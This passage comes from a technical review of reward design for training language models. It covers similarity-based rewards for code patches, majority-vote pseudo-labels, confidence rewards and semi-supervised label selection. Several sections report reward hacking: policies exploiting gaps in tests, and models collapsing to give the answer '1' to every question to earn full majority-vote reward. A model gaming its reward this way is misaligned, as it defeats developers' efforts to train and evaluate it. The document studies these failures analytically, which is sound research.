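*Nemotron-Cascade* keeps the test-free approach but replaces most of the textual comparison. An identical patch gets 1, an unchanged file gets 0 and an unparseable patch gets −1. For anything else, a 72-billion-parameter model judges whether the patch has the same meaning as the developers' version, and its probability of answering "yes" is the reward. This worked better than textual similarity, whose scores the team found unreliable below 0.5. The model can recognise equivalent code, but using it brings back the extra computation and weaknesses of a model-based verifier.

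The final training stage, which used this reward, raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 3.5 to 5.6 points across three models. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 43.1%, slightly above the 42.2% of DeepSWE-32B, which was trained by running tests. A model can therefore reach a competitive score without running any code in its software-repair training. This comparison isn't evidence that the test-free reward is better, because the two models differ in much more than their rewards.

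The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward where they are easy to obtain, and adding similarity when successes are rare. Similarity can replace tests where none are available, but the survey warns against treating it as evidence that a patch is correct. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also notes that methods that don't run the code can respond to style instead of function.

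*SERA* (2026) uses textual overlap to check generated training examples. A model writes a patch, then tries to reproduce it from a description in a second attempt. The score is the share of the first patch's changed lines that also appear in the second. This tolerates small differences, but the second patch can get a perfect score even if it adds harmful changes, because extra lines don't affect the score. A model also wrote the first patch, so agreement between the two doesn't establish that either is correct.

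Tests also score some answers wrongly. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared patches that had passed the benchmark's tests with the developers' own. On average, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' patches in at least one additional test. Some of those differences may be harmless, but they are all in behaviour that the original tests left unchecked.

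*SWE-TRACE* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit gaps in the tests during training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained one policy with the original test suites and another with strengthened ones, on 4,889 tasks each. The comparison suggests that the original tests encourage behavior that is less useful on unfamiliar tasks. A repository with weak tests may therefore need better ones before its rewards are reliable, even though a program can already score every patch.

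## Prompts with no answers, scored by the model's own majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train models on unlabelled prompts, with the model's own most common answer as the pseudo-label. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the team trained each model on the questions of the benchmark it was about to take, without their answers. The same method also works on ordinary training sets. For each prompt it runs like this:

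1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and counts how often each answer occurs.
3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The program keeps 32 of the responses for training. Each one that agrees with the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
5. GRPO updates the weights, and the next vote uses the updated model.

The usual name, majority voting, is slightly misleading because the most common answer wins even if it gets less than half the votes. On AIME 2024, the most common answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially made up only 16.6% of its responses.

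Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out proofs. If two rollouts give "3 hours", two give "180 minutes" and three give "4 hours", a program that doesn't count the first two answers as the same will pick "4 hours", although four of the seven rollouts were right.

### When the vote is wrong

Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 12, three answer 15, and 15 is right. The vote picks 12. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, which gives these advantages:

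| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage under the vote | Advantage under the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | −1.29 | +1.29 |

The vote accepts every wrong rollout and rejects every right one, so Gupta and Joshi's factor $J$ is −1 and the update is exactly the reverse of the correct one. This trains the model to repeat the mistake, whereas a verifier that rejects all eight rollouts only wastes the computation.

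A wrong majority vote does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose that, of 32 rollouts, five give the same wrong answer, three give the right one, and the other 24 each give a different wrong answer. The answer shared by the five becomes the pseudo-label. The 24 correctly get a reward of 0, so 75% of the rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong label a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why their method works on hard problems. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

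The 92% doesn't mean that updates help when the vote is wrong. In the example, the update still raises the probability of the popular wrong answer and lowers that of the right one. The vote accepts 5 of the 29 wrong rollouts and rejects all the right ones, so $J$ is −0.17. More scattered errors bring $J$ closer to zero, but they can't make it positive while the vote is wrong. The prompts with correct votes better explain how training can go in the right direction when most labels are wrong. Their rewards are exactly the true ones, so $J$ is 1. If 37% of prompts have a $J$ of 1 and the rest have −0.17, the average is +0.26. This is only a rough estimate, since prompts don't all count equally.

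### Repeating the vote

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when the vote is repeated. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the winning answer. If the reward stayed fixed and training ran until it had balanced the reward against a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the new probability would be

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

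The odds of the winning answer would be multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update increases them by a smaller factor, and the next majority vote is taken over the updated model's answers.

Suppose each round doubles the odds of answering 12. Over five rounds, the probability of that answer rises from 62.5% to 77%, 87%, 93%, 96% and 98%. By then, all eight rollouts give the answer 12 in about 86% of groups. These groups provide no training signal, and the occasional group that still contains a 15 makes 15 even less likely.

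More rollouts make this error more consistent. When the model answers 12 with probability 62.5%, that answer wins the vote about 76% of the time with eight rollouts, counting ties as half, and about 98% of the time with 64. Extra rollouts help to find the model's most likely answer, but as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, that answer may reflect a systematic error, especially on complex problems.

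He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the winning answer never changes and every update makes some progress. They also trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The winning answers' share of the votes rose from 6.6–15.1% at the start to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

This process, called sharpening, can raise accuracy. Suppose the model gives the right answer 62.5% of the time on three-quarters of the prompts. On the rest, it gives the right answer 37.5% of the time and the same wrong answer 62.5% of the time. Its average accuracy is 56%. After sharpening, it always answers the first group correctly and never the second, so its accuracy is 75%, the same as that of the original majority vote.

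Sharpening each prompt separately therefore explains why accuracy rises and then plateaus, but not why it later falls below its starting point. That fall can happen only if training on some prompts changes the winning answer on others, which the proof assumes does not happen.

### The best results

Zuo and colleagues trained on each benchmark separately. The table gives the percentage of correct responses before and after.

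| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

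The gains in mathematics are large. On MATH-500, the training curve came close to that of a model trained on the same questions with their true answers. After training, a single response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than the original model's majority vote among 64 responses. Sharpening the model's answers to each prompt separately could not do this, so the model must have learned something on some questions that helped with others. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the rest.

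But part of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. The team split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each. Before training, the model scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 36.3% on the middle one. It also wrote its longest responses to the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens out of a limit of 3,072. After training, accuracy on the easiest level was 71.2% and the average length was 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably failing to finish or to present its answer properly, and agreement among rollouts can reward it for fixing that.

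In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems separately. They trained with RLOO, using 16 prompts per step and 32 rollouts per prompt, and measured average accuracy on questions outside the training set, from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At its best, each run roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. With the 12,000 training problems of MATH, or 919 older AIME problems, training on the majority vote matched the best result from training on true answers. With *DAPO*'s 17,398 harder problems, it reached 75% of the final performance that true answers gave.

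### When accuracy falls

On the *DAPO* problems, Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy rise about as fast as it did with true answers, peak after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapse. Each step used 16 prompts, so the peak came roughly halfway through the first pass over the problems. As accuracy fell, the training reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200, the model was answering every prompt with incoherent text followed by a final answer of 1.

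Giving the same answer to every question is an optimal policy under the majority vote. If every rollout answers 1, every rollout matches the majority and gets the full reward, whatever the question. A model trained on a steady supply of new problems can learn this as a general rule, and when the problems are hard, the rule may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same data. Tuning the settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Even with the most stable combination, it came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes. These are the main results from both teams:

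| Training problems | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 919 from AIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No collapse in 10 passes |
| 12,000 from MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse after more than two passes |
| 17,398 from *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| Easiest third of *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No collapse in three passes |
| 32 or 128 from *DAPO* | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | No collapse in 600 steps |
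| 512 or more from *DAPO* | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Collapse within 600 steps |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the number of different problems matters. All these runs had the same number of steps and the same batch size, so the 32-problem runs used each problem 600 times. Across three random selections of problems, all the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was also about twice as high in the 512-problem run as in the 32-problem run. The team suggests that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

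This would also explain why TTRL's test-time training is fairly safe, since benchmarks are small. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and saw no collapse. Shafayat et al. also saw none when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, although the model ended up giving a single answer to nearly every problem.

There is no reason to treat 128 problems as a general limit, though, since the 919 AIME problems caused no collapse in a larger model specialised in mathematics. That run may have been too short for a collapse to appear, because ten passes at 16 problems per step take about 570 steps, roughly where the *DAPO* run peaked.

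### What brings the turn forward

Difficulty seems to matter as well as variety. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the third of the *DAPO* problems where the original model's votes agreed most, which they could identify without true answers. This reached about the same accuracy as training on the whole set with true answers. However, the training reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which leaves little to learn from, and the team accepts that a longer run might still collapse. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also remained stable when trained on the same subset.

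In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained with more rollouts per prompt collapsed sooner, as expected from the arithmetic of repeated votes. Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. Making many small updates from one batch of rollouts sped up collapse, because the rewards came from votes by an older version of the model. With one-prompt updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. Adding a KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic.

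The starting model matters most. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 on the *DAPO* problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not fail until about step 200, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a Qwen model of similar size kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout.

He et al. turn this into a test for choosing a model. They define the "model collapse step" as the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote's rewards agree with the true ones. This happens when nearly all rollouts give the same wrong answer, so each gets a reward of 1 instead of 0. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running RLVR on each.

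The test looks useful, but the evidence is limited. In the version that uses less compute, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so the result may mostly separate weak models from strong ones. The team says the test needs no true answers, but defines it by comparing rewards with the true rewards. A developer without answers would need another way to detect the collapse.

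It is harder to predict whether the vote on a particular prompt is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal framework for this. The obvious indicator is how many rollouts agree, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the winning answer only when agreement is strong. But rollouts can also agree strongly on a wrong answer. He et al. easily found 32 problems on which more than 40% of the responses gave the same wrong answer.

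### Rewards for confidence

Some methods skip the vote and reward the model for being confident. Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions for the next token are from treating every token as equally likely:

$$r_{\text{certainty}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is its length, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Entropy rewards are similar. Entropy, written $H$, is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the reward is the average entropy with a minus sign:

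$$r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, if the model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, self-certainty at that position is 2.08 and the entropy reward is −0.17. If all four are equally likely, self-certainty is 0 and the entropy reward is −1.39.

These rewards don't require a final answer, so a program can compute them for any prompt, even a request for advice. But they depend even less on correctness than a vote does. He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that each failed differently. Entropy rewards led to repetitive text, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because each extra token lowers that probability. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly, and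 neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, got worse results from self-certainty, which collapsed in every combination of model and subject they tested. The results may differ because He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward separately and stopped the comparison after one pass.

### Improvement under random and wrong rewards

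A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a reward carries useful information. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as true ones. If a coin flip decides each reward, the program accepts half the right responses and half the wrong ones, so $J$ is 0. On average, these rewards favour neither right nor wrong responses, so any improvement must come from another effect of training, such as learning the expected format.

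The main reason for caution is that many of the successes come from Qwen models and often fail to carry over to Llama. For example, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on only their 32 problems with popular wrong answers. After 100 steps every pseudo-label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. They take this as evidence that small training sets are safe, but it equally shows that this model can improve on standard benchmarks without any correct labels.

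Another of their experiments is less convincing. They trained the same model on six problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward that mostly favoured wrong responses, and the answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. They had chosen those two from an earlier experiment on 25 problems, in which training on each of the two had also corrected its answer. Only three of the 25 answers changed between right and wrong in that experiment, so these two problems were probably unusually easy to correct.

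Rahman and colleagues tested wrong labels more systematically. They replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, the kind of error a majority vote makes. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong, but Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

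True labels can outweigh false ones even when 70% of the labels are wrong, as long as the model's errors are scattered. With a wrong label, $J$ is minus the share of wrong rollouts that match it. If that share is 30%, the average $J$ over all prompts is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.3, or +0.09. This estimate ignores the division by the standard deviation, which gives rare accepted answers more weight.

Replacing all the labels with majority votes, using 1,024 training problems, reliably improved only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model, in both mathematics and science. An ordinary 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved in science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps, and the Llama models failed.

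This seems to conflict with the gains that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama, including a rise from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500 for a 3-billion-parameter version that Rahman and colleagues also tested. The likely explanation is that Zuo and colleagues tested the model on the same questions they trained it on. Sharpening raises accuracy on those questions towards the accuracy of the original majority vote, even if the model learns nothing that helps with new questions.

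Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the model families to their earlier training. In a separate experiment that trained on only eight problems with true answers, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps, by which point its MATH-500 score had risen 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. A language model judge also found that Llama's reasoning often failed to support its correct answers, which suggests that it was memorising them.

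They then trained the base version of the Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. Majority-vote training then improved its accuracy on unseen problems. It did not do so when the fine-tuning used final solutions without the reasoning, even after the same 52 billion tokens. Different earlier training can therefore overcome Llama's failure, though this took data that included thousands of worked solutions with correct answers.

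### Stopping in time, and other costs

Majority voting avoids labelling but needs enough rollouts for a meaningful vote. Shafayat and colleagues argue that this requires no extra rollouts, since reinforcement learning often uses 16 to 64 per prompt anyway. A developer who would otherwise use eight would have to generate eight times as many responses to match TTRL's 64. TTRL's AIME 2024 run, with 80 passes over 30 problems, required about 154,000 responses. Shafayat and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their final results takes up to 1,000 hours on H200 graphics processors.

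The developer also has to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues reserved 1% of the *DAPO* problems, about 174, with their true answers, and stopped when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so almost any small labelled set would have worked. A developer without labels can watch for a sudden jump in the training reward or KL divergence, but it appears only when accuracy is already falling. A developer could also count how often the model gives the same answer to unrelated prompts.

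Another option is to vote once with the original model and store the results as labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that this was much more stable than repeated voting and gave similar accuracy. Storing the labels removes the incentive to answer 1 every time, because that answer earns a reward only where the stored label is 1. However, the labels can't improve as the model does.

Other remedies use information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to correct popular wrong answers. A developer can also add some true answers to the training data, or pay for answers to selected prompts.

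Some problems can be checked even when nobody has recorded a solution. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking an attempt takes only arithmetic. In an experiment by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models judged their own attempts at 4,000 of these puzzles. Using these judgments as rewards worked much better than using an entropy reward. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, when the model began to exploit its own judgments, but then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. A program could have checked these puzzles perfectly, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the method works on problems that are as hard to check as to solve.

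## A tenth of the answers known, the rest inferred

A developer who can pay for some true answers, but not all of them, can use two kinds of reward in one training run. If a prompt has a reference answer $a^*$, the program compares each rollout with it. If it has none, the program compares each rollout with the majority answer $\tilde a$. For a rollout that ends in the answer $a_i$, this hybrid reward is

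$$r_i=\begin{cases}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a^*] & \text{for a labelled prompt}\\ \mathbb{1}[a_i=\tilde a] & \text{for an unlabelled prompt}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A confidence reward, such as self-certainty, can replace the second line.

The labelled prompts should make collapse less likely. If a model starts to answer 1 to every question, it is rewarded for this on the unlabelled prompts, but on the labelled ones only rollouts that give the true answer are rewarded. This only works early on. Once every rollout ends in 1, all the rollouts in almost every labelled group get a reward of 0, which provides no training signal, so the labels can do little to reverse a collapse. They also don't directly correct a wrong vote on another prompt.

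### The simple mixture

In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the hybrid reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt on problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public mathematics dataset. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three general multiple-choice tests. The team's own method, TraPO, trains on only some of the unlabelled prompts.

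| Training prompts | Reward on unlabelled prompts | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 unlabelled | Majority vote | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labelled | – | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Majority vote | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Self-certainty | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Token entropy | 40.0 | 49.7 |
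| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Probability of the whole response | 39.7 | 52.6 |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labelled | – | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labelled | – | 45.5 | 57.3 |

Simply adding 3,000 unlabelled prompts changed the mathematics average by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, and three of the four mixtures lowered the general average.

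Most of the improvement over the original model evidently needs no labels, since majority voting alone raised the mathematics average from 19.0% to 38.2%. The differences between the methods mostly concern the remaining seven points or so. Part of the improvement must also come from learning to finish a response and present an answer, because the original model scored only 18.2% on ARC-c, a set of school science questions that usually have four options, where guessing would score about 25%.

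### Selecting prompts by their learning curves

TraPO tries to use only the unlabelled prompts whose votes are probably right. It assumes that a model improves on these prompts in much the same way as on the labelled ones.

1. In each epoch (one pass through the data), the model writes eight responses to every prompt.
2. The program records a pass rate for each prompt. For a labelled prompt, this is the share of responses that match the reference answer. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that match the majority vote.
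3. During the first few epochs, called the warm-up, only the labelled prompts update the weights.
4. After the warm-up, the program averages the pass rates of the labelled prompts for each epoch, and compares each unlabelled prompt's pass rates with this average.
5. It selects the 10% of unlabelled prompts that are most similar, plus any others whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
6. The selected prompts join the labelled ones in the GRPO update, and their pass rates join the reference average. The program repeats the selection every epoch.

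The list of a prompt's pass rates is its trajectory. If $u$ is the trajectory of an unlabelled prompt and $v$ is the reference average, their cosine similarity over $t$ epochs is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{t}u_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{t}u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{t}v_j^2}}$$

Suppose the labelled prompts have average pass rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three epochs.

| Unlabelled prompt | Pass rates | Similarity |
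|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.64 |

The model improves on prompt A as it improves on the labelled prompts. On prompt B, it starts out confident and then becomes less so, which suggests that what it is learning from the true answers conflicts with its earlier vote.

The warm-up matters because unlabelled prompts don't affect the weights during this stage. If the rollouts for prompt A increasingly agree, the cause must be what the model learned from labelled problems. After the warm-up, however, training on a selected prompt directly increases agreement with its vote, so a wrong vote can start to produce the rising trajectory that the method selects for.

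Yang and colleagues checked whether similarity predicts accuracy, first using trajectories computed from the true answers. The model did more than 40% better on the tenth of the unlabelled prompts with the most similar trajectories than on the tenth with the least similar. The relationship remained strongly positive when they used majority votes instead, as TraPO has to.

TraPO also did better than other ways of choosing 30% of the unlabelled prompts. Its mathematics average was 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for selection by self-certainty, 40.2% for selection by the probability of the whole response, and 39.7% for random selection. Matching each prompt to its closest labelled prompt, instead of to the average, gave 39.4%. The team's explanation is that easy, medium and hard prompts can all resemble some labelled prompt, so the comparison no longer separates good votes from bad.

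### Limits of the similarity score

Cosine similarity depends on the shape of a trajectory, not its level. A prompt with pass rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scores 1 in the example, even though its winning answer never gets more than 30% of the votes. A wrong answer that became more popular during training, with shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, would also score above 0.99.

The selection rule also seems looser than the results imply. Yang and colleagues give thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 in different places, and prompt B would pass either one. With eight rollouts, the winning answer gets at least one vote if any rollout gives an answer, so its pass rate can't fall below 0.125. Under the average in the example, the lowest possible similarity is 0.43, for a prompt with pass rates of 1, 0.125 and 0.125. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore select every prompt, making TraPO the same as the simple mixture. Either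 real trajectories differ a lot from this example, or the team's program doesn't follow the published rule exactly.

The published results depend heavily on the settings. With 1,000 labels and 3,000 unlabelled prompts, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the mathematics average from 42.6% to 39.6%. Selecting the top half instead of the top tenth lowered it to 38.5%, and shortening the warm-up from five epochs to two lowered it to 39.2%. Each of these changes removes nearly all the gain over training on the labels alone. A developer with few true answers has little data for tuning these settings.

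However, some of these figures look odd. Extending the warm-up from five to eight epochs raises each of the six mathematics scores by 0.3 or 0.6 points and each of the three general scores by exactly 0.5. Between separate training runs, some scores usually rise while others fall. The paper also reports the same nine scores for its main run and for a run with a threshold of 0.5 and a five-epoch warm-up, although the main run used 0.4 and eight epochs according to the appendix. The sensitivity results therefore deserve less weight than the main comparison.

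The paper's theoretical guarantee offers little reassurance. It bounds the error on unlabelled prompts by the error on labelled ones, plus several terms that include

$$1-\bar C+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2G}}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average share of rollouts that agree with the vote, $n$ is the number of unlabelled prompts, $G$ is the number of rollouts per prompt, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The proof uses the winning answer's share of the votes to estimate how often the model gives the true answer, which is reasonable only when the vote is right. If the model has collapsed, all rollouts agree, so $1-\bar C$ is zero when the votes are at their worst. The square root is large even for a sound model. With 3,000 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and $\delta=0.05$, it is 0.85, so the bound would allow 85% of the pseudo-labels to be wrong even if the rollouts agreed perfectly.

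### Matching 45,000 labels with 4,000

*TRAPO* claims that training on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled prompts works better than training on 45,000 labelled ones. The lead in mathematics is 0.1 points. When the team repeated its smaller TraPO experiment three times with the data in different orders, the average varied by about 0.4 points, so the two results are effectively equal. TraPO scored lower than the fully labelled run on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%) and tied with it on Minerva, although the abstract says that TraPO won on all benchmarks.

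The 45,000-label model is also a weak baseline, because its extra 41,000 labels added only 2.4 points to the 43.1% reached by training on the 4,000 labelled prompts alone. The team took the 45,000-label result from an earlier paper instead of training that model. The team also suggests that many passes over a small dataset can work better than fewer passes over a large one, which would favour TraPO for reasons unrelated to the unlabelled prompts. A run with true answers for all 16,000 prompts would have been a better comparison.

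TraPO has a clearer lead on the general tests, at 59.7% against 57.3%. That average varied by about 0.5 points across the three repeated runs. Neither team trained on general questions in this experiment, so it isn't obvious why the unlabelled mathematics problems would help on these tests.

A more practical test used 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled prompts from other subjects. A developer with plenty of answers in mathematics but none in medicine would face this situation. All four simple mixtures did worse than the earlier run on 1,000 labelled problems alone, scoring between 35.2% and 38.6% in mathematics and between 45.8% and 51.9% on the general tests. TraPO reached 41.0% and 56.9%, close to the 41.9% and 57.8% the model reached with true answers for all 2,000 prompts. The non-mathematical prompts still needed short answers that a program could count, so this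 result doesn't extend to requests for advice.

The benefit was small on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the same two kinds of prompt, TraPO raised the model's mathematics average from 17.1% to 20.7%, compared with 19.6% for the best simple mixture and 20.2% for training with all the labels. Every method lowered the general average, from about 21% to between 16% and 19%. Yang and colleagues conclude that labelled prompts are a good guide to unlabelled ones only if the model learns well from the labelled prompts.

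TraPO needs fewer labels but no less computation. A run on 4,000 prompts took about 26 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 25 hours when all the prompts had true answers. The similarity calculation takes almost no time, but the model must respond to every unlabelled prompt in every epoch, including prompts the program doesn't select. With 3,000 unlabelled prompts and an eight-epoch warm-up, the model writes 192,000 responses before any of those prompts can update the weights.

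The label count also omits the validation set, which the team used to choose the best version of the model in every run. This set needs true answers too, and it protects all the methods, including majority voting alone, from a late collapse.

### Checking votes against the model's hidden states

GeoMin, which appeared in June 2026, evaluates a vote using the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model processes text. Zhu and colleagues found that during training the hidden states at the end of correct responses start to point in a different direction from those at the end of incorrect ones. GeoMin learns both directions from responses to labelled prompts, which a program can check, and then looks for them in the responses to unlabelled prompts.

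For each layer, the program takes the hidden state of the response's last token and divides it by its length. This gives a vector $z$ that records only a direction. The program then models the directions of the correct responses with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve for points on a sphere, and does the same for the incorrect responses:

$$f(z)=C_d(\kappa_c)\,\exp(\kappa_c\,\mu_c^\top z)$$

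The class $c$ is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The vector $\mu_c$ is the average direction of that class, $\kappa_c$ is larger when the responses cluster more tightly around it, and $C_d(\kappa_c)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program uses each distribution to calculate an affinity $\rho(z,c)$, which is higher when $z$ points in a direction typical of class $c$.

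Training has two stages. The first uses only the labelled prompts and lasts 100 steps, because the classes of correct and wrong responses overlap heavily in the original model. To separate them faster, GeoMin triples the advantages for prompts on which the classes still overlap, for example when one of a prompt's wrong responses has a higher affinity to the correct class than one of its correct responses does.

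The second stage lasts 300 steps and adds the unlabelled prompts. The program keeps updating the two distributions from labelled responses, and uses only the 10% of layers that separate the classes best. It takes a majority vote for each unlabelled prompt and then gives the vote a confidence score:

$$s=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\sigma_k\sum_{l}\big(\rho(z_k^{(l)},1)-\rho(z_k^{(l)},0)\big)$$

$z_k^{(l)}$ is the direction for rollout $k$ at layer $l$, and $\sigma_k$ is +1 if the rollout agrees with the majority vote and −1 otherwise. The score is high when the rollouts that agree with the vote resemble correct responses and the others resemble incorrect ones.

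In the earlier case, five of eight rollouts answer 12, three answer 15, and 15 is right. If the program uses one layer, and the difference in affinity is −0.4 for each response that ends in 12 and +0.5 for each that ends in 15, the score is $(5\times(-0.4)-3\times0.5)/8=-0.44$. The vote alone would have rewarded the wrong answer, but the negative score suggests a problem with it. GeoMin would probably leave the prompt out. It would not switch the pseudo-label to 15, even though the hidden states favor 15.

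The scores change as the model trains, so a fixed cut-off would not work well. For each batch, the program fits a mixture of two bell curves to the scores of the unlabelled prompts and keeps each prompt that more likely than not belongs to the curve with the higher mean. This compares the scores only with each other, so if nearly all the votes in a batch were wrong, the program would still find a higher-scoring group and train on it.

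It is also unclear what the two directions represent. They might reflect correct reasoning, or something that often accompanies it, such as finishing within the 4,096-token limit. A response cut off at the limit is nearly always wrong and presumably has a distinctive last hidden state. The program keeps relearning the directions from labelled responses, so this shortcut could still help if labelled and unlabelled prompts are similar. It would be less reliable if the unlabelled prompts came from another subject, a case the team did not test.

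### TraPO and GeoMin on the same data

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the harder problems in DeepMath, a mathematics collection, with true answers for 10% of them. They used the same nine benchmarks as *TRAPO*.

| Method | True answers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Majority vote | None | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| Majority vote, simple mixture | 10% | 43.2 | 67.8 |
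| TraPO | 10% | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| GeoMin | 10% | 47.9 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 100% | 46.7 | 70.0 |

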